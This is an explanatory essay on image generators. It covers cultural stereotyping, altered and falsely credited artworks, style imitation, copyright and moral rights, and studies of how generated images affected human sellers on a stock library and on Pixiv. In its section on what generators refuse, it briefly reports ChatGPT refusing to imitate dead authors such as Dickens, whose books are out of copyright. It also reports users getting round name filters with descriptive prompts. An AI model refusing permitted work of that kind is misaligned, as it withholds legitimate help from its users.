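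A shortage of photographs can't be the whole explanation, since there are plenty of Switzerland. Urman and colleagues found it among the most flattened places, and the Swiss evaluators in the study by Kiden and colleagues found a stereotype in every picture. Here the problem may be which pictures circulate. The evaluators pointed out that Switzerland promotes this idealised image of itself, partly to attract tourists. Uganda has much less influence over its image. Workshop participants thought that some pictures of African children resembled those that aid organisations have long distributed.

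Western defaults matter most when a prompt names no place. In the workshops, the prompt "standard breakfast" almost always produced bacon and eggs, though no dish is standard everywhere. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* (Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined 180 images from Stable Diffusion XL and concluded that its default person was white, able-bodied and masculine. That was a close reading of one older generator, and newer ones differ in the gender of the people they draw.

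The tools that researchers and developers use to grade generators may make stereotyping worse. Alsudais had three AI models score how well each picture matched its prompt. Pictures with traditional dress scored higher when the prompt named a country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the country's name was removed. A developer who trained a generator to do well on such scores would be rewarding it for stereotypes.

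### What might help

Users can write better prompts only if they know what is missing. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that the prompt "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", a long racing boat from Kerala, produced pictures that had little to do with the boat, so the researchers used fuller descriptions instead. Prompt revision can help by supplying a description for users who don't have one, but some of the revised prompts added unnecessary atmosphere, such as "nostalgia and serenity" for a board game.

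Relying on prompts to fix pictures also puts the work on the people whom generators serve worst. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, participants from minority cultures needed more attempts than others to get a usable picture, and some never got one. Even a precise request can fail, as when a prompt asked for Indigenous Americans in caps and the generator still gave them feathers.

Changing the revision step is probably the easiest remedy, since companies can rewrite its instructions without retraining the generator. They could also show users the revised prompt and let them reject it. Neither change would remove the curry and bindis that generators add to images of India even when the prompt isn't revised. The Gemini episode also suggests that a rule meant to correct one bias will be applied to prompts it doesn't suit, unless the system can tell when a prompt leaves a detail open.

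Generators could also look up reference material before drawing, as the method in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025) does. The method made factual images more accurate with generators from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, although the gains were smaller on subjects that strong generators already handled well. Looking things up should help most with the rare subjects on which architectural historians found so many errors. However, a search can only find what people have put online, and a search for Swiss homes will still turn up many chalets.

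Generators need better data on subjects that are poorly documented online. Iványi-Bitter and colleagues want museums and archives to provide images with descriptions in several languages, developers to use these to adapt their generators, and experts to review the results. This could teach a generator the difference between Hungarian and Romanian embroidery. But participants in workshops run by Kiden and colleagues worried that companies would extract the material and that communities would lose control of it.

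They therefore wanted companies to go beyond consultation by hiring cultural experts, involving communities before and after a system's release, and offering a way to report errors along with an explanation. One participant suggested that a generator should refuse to depict communities that do not want it to. This would suit the Aboriginal body markings better than extra data would, though a blanket refusal would repeat what the filters did to Sudan. Each community would have to make that decision, and it isn't always obvious who can speak for it.

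### No single authentic picture

A sceptic can object that all of this assumes a correct image of each culture, when none exists. Some Ugandans live in flats and others in thatched huts, and the people researchers consult disagree. One picture generated in the workshops showed children using technology in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa, but a British participant thought the children looked regimented, unlike those in a more generic picture, who seemed to be enjoying a museum. A company that let either participant define the right picture would replace one stereotype with another.

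This is a good objection to any single score for cultural accuracy, and it is part of the reason Kiden and colleagues gave up their plan for a universal benchmark. But it doesn't apply to plain mistakes. Vada pav is not a burger, Saraswati does not play the guitar, and lederhosen are Bavarian, regardless of what French-speaking Swiss people think. A cook, a worshipper or a costume historian could quickly settle each of these, and the disagreements about the Congolese children do not affect them.

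When a request has no single right answer, the problem is repetition. One picture of a Ugandan hut is accurate, but hundreds of huts and no flats are a stereotype. The practical remedy is to vary the pictures, which does not require anyone to decide what the real Uganda looks like. Workshop participants suggested that a chatbot could respond to an ambiguous request by offering several settings, such as different kinds of doctors, or by asking the user for more information before it draws. Someone who asks for a home in Kampala could then choose between a flat, a bungalow and a house on the edge of the city, and would learn that all three exist.

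## Altered artworks and imitated styles

Anyone can compare a generated version of a painting with the original, whereas there is no single correct picture of Kampala. The effect on the painting or the painter is harder to describe, because critics use "theft" for several different acts.

Marta Lind, an invented painter, is best known for a picture of a harbour half hidden in fog. If a user asks a generator for that picture and gets a nearly identical image, that is reproduction. If the user uploads the painting and has the generator add ships to the fog, that is alteration. A generated picture of a foggy railway station in Lind's style, a scene she never painted, is style imitation. Posting that picture online as "Station, by Marta Lind" is false credit. Reproduction and alteration require a particular painting, while style imitation requires only Lind's way of painting and false credit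 requires only her name.

### How each one happens

Image generators can learn to reproduce famous artworks during training. Thousands of web pages show the *Mona Lisa* under its title, so a network trained to generate images from captions does best on that caption by memorizing the painting. Developers can reduce this effect by removing duplicates from the training data.

Generators reproduce famous characters in a similar way. In March 2026 a team at Sony, which owns many characters, tested 14 generators with prompts for 201 characters, celebrities and logos. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, report that most of the generators produced something recognisable in 30% to 45% of attempts. Prompts that described the subject without naming it still worked 27% to 28% of the time on average. These figures are rough, since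 the software that judged the images matched human labels about 68% of the time. The test also doesn't show how often generators reproduce whole works, because a new picture of Mickey Mouse isn't a copy of any one drawing.

A user alters a picture by uploading it and asking for a change. When a diffusion model extends a painting, it keeps the painted part, fills the empty area with noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt and the neighbouring paint, so the new part continues the lines and colours at the edge. Some newer generators redraw the whole picture, so parts the user wanted to keep can change.

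The simplest way to imitate an artist's style is to type the artist's name. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) found that about a quarter of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts from Midjourney users named at least one artist. A name has less effect in a long prompt full of other instructions. In two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, names often had little or no effect, possibly because the developers had filtered the training data. Users can get around this by describing the style, uploading an example, or fine-tuning a generator, which means training it further on a small collection of pictures. According to *StyleGuard* (2025), as few as 20 works by an artist are often enough for fine-tuning.

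Generated pictures are falsely credited to artists mostly because of what people and search engines do with them afterwards. For example, a user prompts for a picture "by Edward Hopper" and posts the result with the prompt as its title, and a search engine then matches it to searches for his name.

### Keith Haring's blank canvas

Keith Haring painted *Unfinished Painting* in 1989, a few months before he died of AIDS-related complications. Black and white figures on purple fill the upper left corner, some of the purple paint drips below them, and the rest of the canvas is bare. Artnet News' *A Keith Haring Painting 'Completed' Using A.I. Generates Backlash* interprets the bare canvas as the gap left by the people who had died in the epidemic.

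On 31 December 2023 a user of the social network X replied to an older post about Keith Haring's unfinished painting with a version in which an image generator had covered the whole canvas with Haring-like patterns. The user wrote that AI could now complete "what he couldn't finish". Hyperallergic's *Ethical Questions Arise After AI "Completes" Keith Haring Painting* reports that commenters called the picture a "travesty" and "cruel". Know Your Meme's *Keith Haring Unfinished Painting AI Controversy* (2024) calls the post likely bait.

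The post misrepresented Haring's *Unfinished Painting*, though it left the canvas untouched. Anyone who believed the post would have thought that Haring ran out of time, when in fact he chose to stop. They would also have seen the picture without the one feature that carries its meaning. Marcel Duchamp left the original unharmed too when he drew a moustache on a reproduction of the *Mona Lisa* in 1919, but his joke only works on people who know the *Mona Lisa*, and far fewer people know *Unfinished Painting*. Comments on X quickly corrected the post.

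The people who were angry knew the painting and weren't deceived. They complained that filling it in treated a memorial as an unfinished job. That is an insult to Haring and to others who died, whether or not the filled-in version is any good.

Generators do something similar without being asked. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) invited twelve contemporary artists to lend three works each and had ChatGPT make two new pictures in the manner of each work. In *Back to Back with a Copy*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Google's Nano Banana Pro. The prompt told both generators not to improve on the original, yet both frequently finished works that the artists had left unfinished on purpose. The Romanian artist Ion Grigorescu, who had left one painting incomplete, found ChatGPT's version overdone, apart from the bed cover. Ciprian Mureșan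 had painted communist youth as villains to mock the propaganda of the 1980s, but both generators produced wholesome young drummers, the image he was mocking. Most pictures online are finished and sincere, which probably explains both mistakes.

People also alter famous paintings in this way on purpose. When OpenAI introduced a tool for extending pictures in 2022, it showed Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* standing in a cluttered room. The result is clever and deceives few people, because the painting is so well known. But it suggests that the room was always there, just out of view. A photograph does leave out surroundings that existed, whereas Vermeer painted only a girl against a dark background.

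The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam had a better reason to extend a painting in 2021, because it was reconstructing parts that had been cut off. Someone trimmed Rembrandt's *Night Watch* in 1715 to fit a wall, and a small seventeenth-century copy shows what was on the missing strips. The museum trained software to paint those strips in Rembrandt's manner, hung them around the canvas for a few months and told visitors what they were.

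### The wrong Hopper

Most people know most paintings only from reproductions, so it matters which reproduction they find first. Futurism's *Top Google Result for "Edward Hopper" an AI-Generated Fake* (2023) reported that in May 2023 the top Google result for the American painter Edward Hopper was a generated picture. According to The Express Tribune's *AI-generated historic paintings are flooding Google search results*, its maker had prompted for a woman looking out of a window "by Edward Hopper" and posted the picture on a marketplace for designs. Google fixed the result. A few weeks later, the top result for Johannes Vermeer was a strangely photographic version of *Girl with a Pearl Earring*.

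In March 2025, the first image in search results for Vincent van Gogh was an AI-generated guess at what the painter really looked like, ahead of two of his real self-portraits. The Daily Dot confirmed this with its own search. The top result for Hieronymus Bosch was an AI-generated *Garden of Earthly Delights* from a blog full of AI slop, according to 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result*.

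Users happened to notice these few cases, and nobody seems to have measured how common such cases are. Their effects also differ. A reader who takes the fake Hopper for a real one has a false belief about what Hopper painted, and the fake Bosch misleads people about a particular work. The van Gogh face came from a newspaper article about the painter and may have been harmless there, but it became misleading when the search page showed it beside the self-portraits without the article.

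### Greg Rutkowski's name

Museums preserve an accurate record of Hopper's work, but the record of Greg Rutkowski's is mainly on the internet. Rutkowski is a living Polish illustrator who paints dragons and battles for games such as *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*. By September 2022, Rutkowski's name had appeared in about 93,000 Stable Diffusion prompts on Lexica, a site that collects them, at least roughly ten times as often as Picasso's. By the following year, Rutkowski put the total across several generators at over 400,000, according to the BBC's *AI*. People added the name because it made pictures look good, whatever their subject. Some generators offered it as a ready-made option.

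Rutkowski at first hoped this might bring him new admirers. Then a search for one of his published pieces turned up pictures that carried his name but were generated from other people's prompts. Some users had even signed them "Greg Rutkowski", according to Creative Bloq's *It's terrifying*. The main complaint in Hyperallergic's *He's Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It* is that such pictures were making his real work hard to find in searches.

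Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, to remove their work. An update then made artists' names less effective as prompts. Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* describes how a user soon built an add-on that brought back Rutkowski's style. Even if a company changes its next model, it can't recall copies of the old one, and anyone with a folder of the artist's pictures can train a new add-on.

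### The Ghibli portraits

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, based on its GPT-4o model. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had passed a written prompt to a separate generator, DALL-E. The new one could redraw a photograph while keeping the people and their poses. Within hours users were turning selfies, family photos and well-known news pictures into images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined in, and someone remade the trailer for *The Lord of the Rings* in the same style.

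The 700 million images made with ChatGPT in the first week include every kind of picture, and nobody has published a count of the Ghibli ones. Many users only wanted an affectionate portrait of their children, but the White House posted a Ghibli-style picture of a weeping, handcuffed woman whom immigration officers had arrested.

Reporters soon began quoting Miyazaki's 2016 remark that he was "utterly disgusted" by a demonstration of AI animation. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) recounts the episode. The remark is weak evidence of his view of the portraits, because the demonstration showed a computer-animated body dragging itself along by its head, not an imitation of anyone's drawings. Studio Ghibli had no comment.

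The strongest criticism came from Megumi Ishitani, who directed the anime special *One Piece Fan Letter* and does not speak for Ghibli. Al Bawaba's *One Piece Fan Letter director criticizes Ghibli AI trend* (2025) reports that on 2 April Ishitani told the trend's participants on X that they had "tainted Ghibli". Shinzo's *Use of AI in Ghibli art outrages One Piece director* translates posts in which Ishitani also said that the pictures were hurting the value of the Ghibli brand and called for legal action. Taint and lost brand value are separate complaints, because a style can lose its dignity without the studio selling fewer tickets.

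Defenders of the trend replied that artists have always learned by imitation, and art history supports them. Giorgio Vasari imitated Raphael and Michelangelo, and Caravaggio's followers painted like him. Some of the artists in the ChatGPT experiment also imitate others. Grigorescu has made works after the Swiss artist Adolf Wölfli, and Mureșan has remade pieces by Andrea Mantegna and Maurizio Cattelan. Dinu and colleagues note that critics once saw such imitation, or pastiche, as a lack of creativity, but that many now see it as a tribute.

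But this argument defends imitation as a way of learning, and most people who made a Ghibli portrait weren't learning to draw. We tolerate a student's imitations partly because we expect the student to make original work later. A better defence of the portraits is that they pleased many people, few of whom would have paid an animator. That defence doesn't cover a company that uses generated Ghibli-style images to sell insurance.

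### Can imitation do harm if nothing is copied?

Few of the portraits can have copied a frame from any film, and most imitations of Rutkowski copy no particular painting. The argument that these images still harm artists starts from the value of a recognisable style, which clients hire for and audiences know the artist by. That value depends on the style being hard for other people to produce, and generators make it easy. Pictures in the style then multiply until it no longer identifies the artist, and some of them show things the artist would hate to be linked with.

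Some artists' livelihoods depend on more than their style. Harry Hambley, who draws the popular internet character Ketnipz, told the BBC that people care about the personality behind the drawings, which an imitator can't easily supply. Ghibli also has its stories and characters. Rutkowski paints single pictures for other companies' games, so he has less besides his style to set his work apart.

Human imitators have always existed, and Rutkowski's own style owes a lot to older masters. But imitators were few because a good imitation took skill and time. Rutkowski spends 20 to 40 hours on an illustration, and a human imitator would need about as long. Robert Brauneis, a law professor quoted in The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), says nobody could previously imitate individual creators this well and this cheaply.

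How well image generators imitate an artist's style is open to dispute. When Dinu and colleagues asked twelve artists how far they recognised their own style in the imitations, ChatGPT's pictures averaged 3.58 out of 10 and Gemini's 4.99. Software measurements suggested that both generators matched colour and texture closely but did much worse on composition. The British artist Tom Chamberlain, who builds up drawings through repeated marks and erasures, said the results made one "want more hand, more touch". Rutkowski, however, admits that he finds it hard to tell some generated pictures from real ones. Fantasy painting may be easier to imitate than conceptual art, and artists judge their own work more strictly than buyers, who may only need something close.

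There is little evidence that imitation makes people stop associating a style with its artist. Searches for Rutkowski return AI-generated images because his name is in the captions, and an unlabelled dragon in the same style would not appear, so the results don't show that his style has lost its link to him. For a famous studio, imitation may even be free advertising. The worry is more plausible for a lesser-known artist, whose real paintings might seem generic or AI-made to a viewer who has seen a hundred imitations.

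The harm of unwanted association is easier to see. Nobody thought Ghibli had drawn the woman in handcuffs, but the picture used the gentleness of its films to make light of an arrest. Caricaturists and advertisers have long borrowed famous styles in this way, though, and letting artists forbid it would also rule out much satire. The objection is stronger when the artist's name accompanies the picture, but then the problem is again false credit.

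Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows that artists are harmed, not that they are wronged. A young illustrator who learns to paint like Rutkowski and charges half as much also leaves Rutkowski worse off, and most people would call that competition. Critics who think an image generator is different usually add that it was trained on the artist's pictures without permission, or that no artist could compete with its price.

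### Why the law leaves style alone

Copyright protects the particular picture an artist makes but not ideas or methods, and courts generally treat style the same way as ideas and methods. If copyright covered style, the first person to paint in dots could have stopped everyone else from doing so until 70 years after the painter's death. Judges would also have to decide where one style ends and another begins, which is hard even with software. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) scored pictures that four generators made from prompts naming an artist. For Francisco Goya, a high score showed that a picture looked like an etching but not that it looked like a Goya.

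Someone who imitates a style can still infringe copyright by copying specific details. Saul Steinberg's 1976 *New Yorker* cover showed the world shrinking away beyond Manhattan. The poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used the same idea in a similar style, and in 1987 a New York court ruled against the film's makers because the poster also copied details such as particular buildings. By the same reasoning, a family portrait in the Ghibli style is probably lawful, but a picture of Totoro, one of the studio's characters, may not be. Whether training the generator was lawful is a separate dispute.

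Some imitations also copy parts of existing works. Philip Patkowitsch, one of the twelve artists, thought Gemini's versions presented the originals well, but only because they reused parts of them, and he raised the question of copyright infringement. ChatGPT put a version of Grigorescu's unfinished painting into a picture meant to imitate Patkowitsch.

Moral rights belong to the author personally and usually stay with them even if they sell the copyright. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, includes authors' rights to be named and to object to changes that would damage their honour or reputation. Britain adds a right not to be named as the author of somebody else's work, which lasts until 20 years after the person's death.

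These rights matter most when a work is altered or falsely credited. The best precedent for the Haring case concerns a colourised version of John Huston's film *The Asphalt Jungle*, which a French television channel wanted to show. Huston's heirs objected, and in 1991 France's highest court sided with them, even though the black-and-white original still existed untouched. American law on these rights is much narrower, covering originals and small signed editions but not reproductions, so it would not help against a doctored image on X. Haring's heirs would have a better claim under ordinary copyright, which lasts until 2060, because the "completed" picture contains the painted corner. The picture's maker could argue that this was fair use, the American exception for purposes such as comment and parody.

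Moral rights would help Rutkowski less, because they protect works from changes and a generated dragon changes none of Rutkowski's works. A British-style right against false attribution could apply if a seller called the dragon a Rutkowski, but probably not if the seller called it only "fantasy dragon, oil style".

### What generators refuse

Some companies are stricter about style than the law. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says that the company's generator will refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, a rule already announced for DALL-E 3 in 2023. During the Ghibli trend, OpenAI said it still allowed "broader studio styles". The distinction is thin, since many users wanted the look they associate with Miyazaki, who is alive. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that ChatGPT also applied the policy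 inconsistently, producing Ghibli-style pictures in some attempts and refusing others with a copyright warning.

OpenAI has not published figures on how often the living-artist rule works. Its safety documents for the two latest generators, from April and September 2026, give results for things like violence and sexual content but don't mention artists' styles. In a ChatGPT experiment by Dinu and colleagues, the chatbot made all 72 pictures even though the artists were all alive and the prompt asked for new works in which "the original artist" should be recognisable. The prompt included uploaded artworks but no names.

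Tests on characters and celebrities show the same weakness. Hoag and colleagues found that the strictest commercial generators refused about 80% of prompts that named their subject. Overall, the 14 generators tested refused only 7% to 8% of prompts that described the subject without naming it. The three open models, which the team ran on its own computers, refused nothing. The test didn't include artists' styles, but a filter that looks for names would also miss prompts that describe a style without naming the artist.

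Companies also disagree about whether to refuse at all. In a July 2026 comparison of chatbots asked to write like living authors, ChatGPT refused, Claude complied with caveats and Gemini complied without them. By the end of that month ChatGPT was also refusing to imitate dead authors, including Charles Dickens, whose books have been out of copyright for generations. The comparison covered only text, but Gemini complied just as readily when asked to imitate the twelve artists' pictures.

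Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bans artists' names from the prompts, titles and keywords of generated pictures in its stock library. Adobe can't easily check what a contributor typed into another company's generator, but it can check titles and keywords, which put the wrong pictures under Hopper's and Rutkowski's names.

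## Competition between generated and human-made images on image platforms

Adobe keeps artists' names off the generated images in its stock library, but it sells those images alongside photographs and drawings made by people, so buyers can choose either. Platforms like this are useful for studying competition because they record what people upload, save and buy. Economists have used such records to measure how the arrival of generated images affected human artists.

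### Substitution, crowding out and market expansion

Generated images are substitutes for photographs if some buyers choose them instead of licensing a photograph. Crowding out is a fall in human-made work caused by the arrival of generated work in the same market. Market expansion is a rise in total sales. Crowding out and market expansion can happen together, so defenders of image generators can be right that sales are growing while critics are right that artists are disappearing.

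Suppose a stock library receives 100 photographs of lighthouses a month and sells 25 of them. It then starts accepting generated images. Photographers now add 80 pictures a month and sell 16, while newcomers add 120 generated ones and sell 24. Total sales have grown from 25 to 40, so the market has expanded. Photographers upload a fifth less than before, which is crowding out if the generated images caused it. They have also lost nine sales, so up to nine buyers took a generated image in place of a photograph. The other 15 or more sales of generated images are new business, perhaps from bloggers who had never found a lighthouse photograph they liked.

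The share of photographs that sell is a better sign of substitution than a fall in uploads. Uploads might fall because photographers leave out of anger at the new policy, and buyers would then have fewer photographs to choose from. In the example, the share that sells drops from 25% to 20%, so even the photographers who stayed find it harder to sell a picture.

### A stock library admits generated images

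Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a stock library with almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and every image has the same price. Sellers receive 33% of the net price, so if a buyer pays $30 for ten images, the sellers earn about $1 per image.

In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept generated images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. It still barred generated images that showed real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns, so Goldberg and Lam used brand images as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study. They treated each search keyword as a small market and compared 1,445 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand keywords, such as "Starbucks". The keywords covered about 3.3 million images by 62,000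 sellers.

Before turning to the data, they built a simple model of such a market. Sellers compare the cost of making an image with what they expect to earn from it, and some find photography cheaper while others find prompting cheaper. Buyers first decide whether searching the library is worth the trouble. They are more likely to search if the library is large and if they usually like what they find. Each buyer then looks at one image at random and buys it if it is good enough. A seller's prospects follow from this:

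chance of a sale = (buyers who search ÷ images on offer) × chance that a buyer likes the image

Generators make images cheaper to produce, so more of them are offered for sale, and each becomes harder to sell unless more buyers arrive. Economists call this congestion. Total sales rise if the generated images are good, or add enough variety, and so attract new buyers. If the images are bad, buyers may get tired of searching through them and leave, which reduces total sales. The model allows either result, so data is needed to determine which one occurred. The model also assumes that buyers search at random, whereas real buyers type in keywords and can filter out generated images.

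In the paper's introduction, Goldberg and Lam report that the number of new images rose by 78% and sales by 39%. Both figures are too low because they treat regression coefficients on a logarithmic scale as percentages. A coefficient b means a change of e^b − 1, so the coefficient of 0.786 for new images is a 119% increase, as they report later in the paper, and the coefficient of 0.390 for sales is a 48% increase. The table shows the converted results for the period after the policy took effect, along with revised results from Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the abstract of a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026.

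| Change relative to brand keywords | 2025 paper | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

Both versions show the market expanding while human-made images lose ground, but they differ on how much it expanded. The gain to the market is less certain than the loss to human sellers because it is more sensitive to when sales took place, which Goldberg and Lam could not observe. Their main analysis assigned each sale to the month the image was uploaded. When they instead spread sales over the following months in a typical pattern, the rise in total sales shrank to about 13%, while the fall in sales of human-made images was still about 34%.

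The fall in the number of human sellers includes people who switched entirely to generators as well as those who gave up selling.

Some of the crowding out began before most generated images arrived. In the six months after the announcement, uploads of human-made images fell by about 14% and the number of people uploading them fell by about 16%. Few of those people could have lost sales to generated images by then. Goldberg and Lam read the sellers' forums from that period and found frustration, including the question "how can we compete?", but no posts about quitting. Discouragement or protest may explain a good part of the later 20% fall in uploads.

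Separate evidence of substitution is that the share of new human-made images that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, although a measure of their quality did not fall. If some photographers leaving had been the only change, the remaining ones should have found it easier to sell their work.

### A seller's chance of a sale

The introduction to Goldberg and Lam's paper gives sales as 1.39 times their former level and the number of new images as 1.78 times. Together, these figures seem to show that a new image's chance of selling fell by 22%, since 1.39 / 1.78 = 0.78. The division is valid because both figures cover the same images. The sales figure counts how many of a month's new images ever found a buyer and excludes sales of older images.

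With the converted figures, the result is 1.48 / 2.19 = 0.67, a fall of a third. Goldberg and Lam also directly measured the share of new images that sold, which fell by 4.8 percentage points. Ordinary keywords had sold 24% of their new images before the policy, so the share dropped to about 19%, a fall of a fifth. The direct measure is probably the better guide, because the regressions on counts add one to each count before taking the logarithm, which distorts the results for keywords with only a few sales a month.

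If a seller's pictures sell 20% less often at a fixed price, the seller earns 20% less per upload and has to upload 25% more to make up for it. Uploading more is easy with a generator but much harder for a photographer who has to travel and hire models.

The paper's appendix also allows a rough estimate of how many sales human sellers lost to generated images. In an average ordinary keyword, total sales rose by about 3.4 a month while sales of human-made images fell by about 3.5. Generated images therefore had about seven sales a month, half of them new business and half replacing human sales. The margins of error are wide, and some of the human sales may have been lost because photographers had stopped uploading. The 3.4 extra sales required a net increase of about 53 images per keyword per month.

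### Which sellers lost most

Goldberg and Lam describe niche subjects as particularly at risk because generated images can come to dominate them. Their results are mixed. The number of new images rose by about 160% in keywords that had fewer images than the median and by 85% in larger ones, so generated images did arrive in greater proportion in the small keywords. But uploads of human-made images fell by only 13% in the small keywords, compared with 25% in the large ones.

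Uploads of human-made images fell by 17% for keywords mainly about people and by 23% for other keywords. The library requires a signed release for any recognisable person, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this helped photographers set their work apart. The difference between the two declines is small and statistically weak, so it gives little support to the idea that releases protect photographers.

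The sellers who left seem to have been the weaker ones. To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on images from before the policy to score how likely an image was to sell. The average score of new human-made images rose slightly. But the scores reflect what buyers wanted before 2023, so they may undervalue unfamiliar work. Sales of human-made images also became more concentrated among fewer sellers. Concentration rose by 539 points from an average of 1,400 on the index used by US competition authorities, which consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

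### Was the comparison with brands fair?

Brand keywords followed similar trends to ordinary ones before the policy, which is the main requirement for comparing them. But brand keywords are an unusual market, where buyers took 82% of new images, compared with 24% elsewhere. News about a company can also change demand for pictures of its shops without affecting demand for pictures of tennis balls.

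The policy may also have affected brand keywords, because many sellers work in both markets. The measured loss would be too small if photographers left the library altogether and so stopped uploading pictures of Starbucks too, and too large if they moved from tennis balls to Starbucks to escape the competition. Goldberg and Lam tried to reduce this problem by giving more weight to brand keywords whose images were less like those under ordinary keywords. This reduced the estimated fall in uploads of human-made images from 20% to 13%, and in the number of people uploading them from 22% to 17%.

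As with viewers who leave Pixiv, the comparison cannot detect buyers who leave the library altogether, such as a bakery that now generates its own pictures. Goldberg and Lam think this is unlikely to matter much, because buyers go to a stock library partly for secure rights. Picture agencies are less confident. Their trade body, CEPIC, calculates in *The Silent Collapse* that agencies and stock libraries would lose $232 million to $698 million a year if generators displaced 5% to 15% of demand. CEPIC assumed those percentages rather than measuring them.

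### Illustrators on Pixiv

Artists on Pixiv compete for viewers before they compete for money. Kim and colleagues examined 10.5 million posts from April 2021 to March 2023, all by artists who had joined the site before NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. They compared almost 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, who were less exposed to image generators.

Illustrators' monthly uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and the gap was between 5% and 18% in individual months. Uploads fell by 14.3% among illustrators who linked to shops or paid subscriptions in more than half of their posts, compared with 9.4% among other illustrators, though the evidence that the two groups differ is only moderately strong. The first group depends on viewers for income, so its members have more reason to stop uploading when they lose viewers.

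The most productive illustrators cut back the most. Uploads by the top 1%, who had averaged more than 12 pictures a month, fell by about 15%. The least productive half uploaded about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that some of them used a generator for first sketches or details, which the data would not show. Previous studies of prominent artists on DeviantArt and Unsplash found declines of 21% to 38%. Kim and colleagues think such figures overstate the effect on artists in general.

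Established artists rarely adopted the new tool openly. Only 0.49% of illustrators and 0.27% of comic artists generated more than half of their later posts. People who joined after the launch uploaded about 90% of the generated pictures. New illustrators who relied on generators averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. For most established artists, generators therefore brought competition from newcomers but no help with their own work.

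### Loss of attention

Pixiv users can bookmark pictures to save them to their own collections. After the launch, illustrations received 28.5% to 32.4% fewer bookmarks per month than they would have if they had followed the same trend as comics. Kim and colleagues consider this drop a main reason why illustrators uploaded less, since attention brings them subscriptions and requests.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei, 2024) helps to explain the loss of bookmarks. It analysed 15.2 million Pixiv posts from January 2022 to January 2024 and found that weekly uploads had risen by more than 50% by May 2023, with no matching rise in views or comments. If uploads rise by 50% and total views stay the same, the average picture gets a third fewer views. That is close to the loss of bookmarks, although views and bookmarks do not necessarily change together. The stock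 library's sales rose when it gained images, but Pixiv's viewers apparently had no more time to spend looking at pictures.

In the first three months after upload, generated illustrations received an average of 63 bookmarks a month and human-made ones 75. In Wei's comparison of pictures from one week in May 2023, the median generated picture had more views than the median human-made one. But human-made pictures had 33% more views at the cutoff for the most viewed 10% of each kind, and 200% more at the cutoff for the top 1%. Wei concludes that amateurs may suffer more than the best-known artists.

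This fits a prediction in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), a simulation in which generators take over the cheapest work, the middle of the market empties, and human artists survive in an expensive niche. Other findings do not fit it. On Pixiv, the least active illustrators uploaded more images and the most active uploaded fewer, though an artist who uploads a lot is not necessarily popular.

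### Crowded franchises

Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art of franchises such as Pokémon, and generated pictures flooded some franchises much more than others. Kim and colleagues measured this "invasion" by dividing the monthly number of generated illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. This ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact*, at more than 0.5, and close to zero for many other franchises. Differences in training data and in how strictly owners enforce their copyright may explain some of this variation.

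The estimates imply that bookmarks on illustrations fell by about 45% more in a heavily invaded franchise, with a score of 0.5, than in one with no generated pictures. Uploads also fell more, by about 7% for the same difference in scores, but this result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.075). These differences strengthen the case that competition caused the declines, because a general dislike of AI should have discouraged artists whatever franchise they drew. They do not prove it, since franchises differ in other ways, such as how devoted their fans are.

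Artists on Pixiv attach tags such as "black hair" to help viewers find their pictures, and some moved away from the tags that generated images had invaded most. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags were most invaded had been choosing about a fifth of their tags from the most invaded ones, and this share fell by almost three percentage points relative to other illustrators. Illustrators in the most invaded franchises also spread their work more widely, with the average number of franchises they drew in a month rising by 0.06, equivalent to one artist in 17 adding a franchise. Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging against risk.

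Artists who drop a tag can lose viewers who search for it. Adding a franchise may mean learning to draw new characters for an audience that doesn't know the artist. On the stock library, human sellers also moved into niches, according to the abstract of Goldberg's 2026 talk. Such moves may make human-made work more varied, but an artist who makes them to escape competition is probably worse off than before.

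### Were comic artists a fair comparison?

Generators also produced some comics, and for more than a fifth of comic artists, illustrations made up over 40% of their work. Any harm to comic artists makes the measured effect on illustrators too small.

The estimated loss for illustrations could also be too large for other reasons. Viewers tired of generated illustrations may have turned to comics, and the method would count that gain for comics as a further loss for illustrations. Attention to the two kinds of post also diverged slightly in the two months before NovelAI launched. Kim and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022, where artists sell self-published work. However, Stable Diffusion came out the same month, so the period before NovelAI already included some generated pictures.

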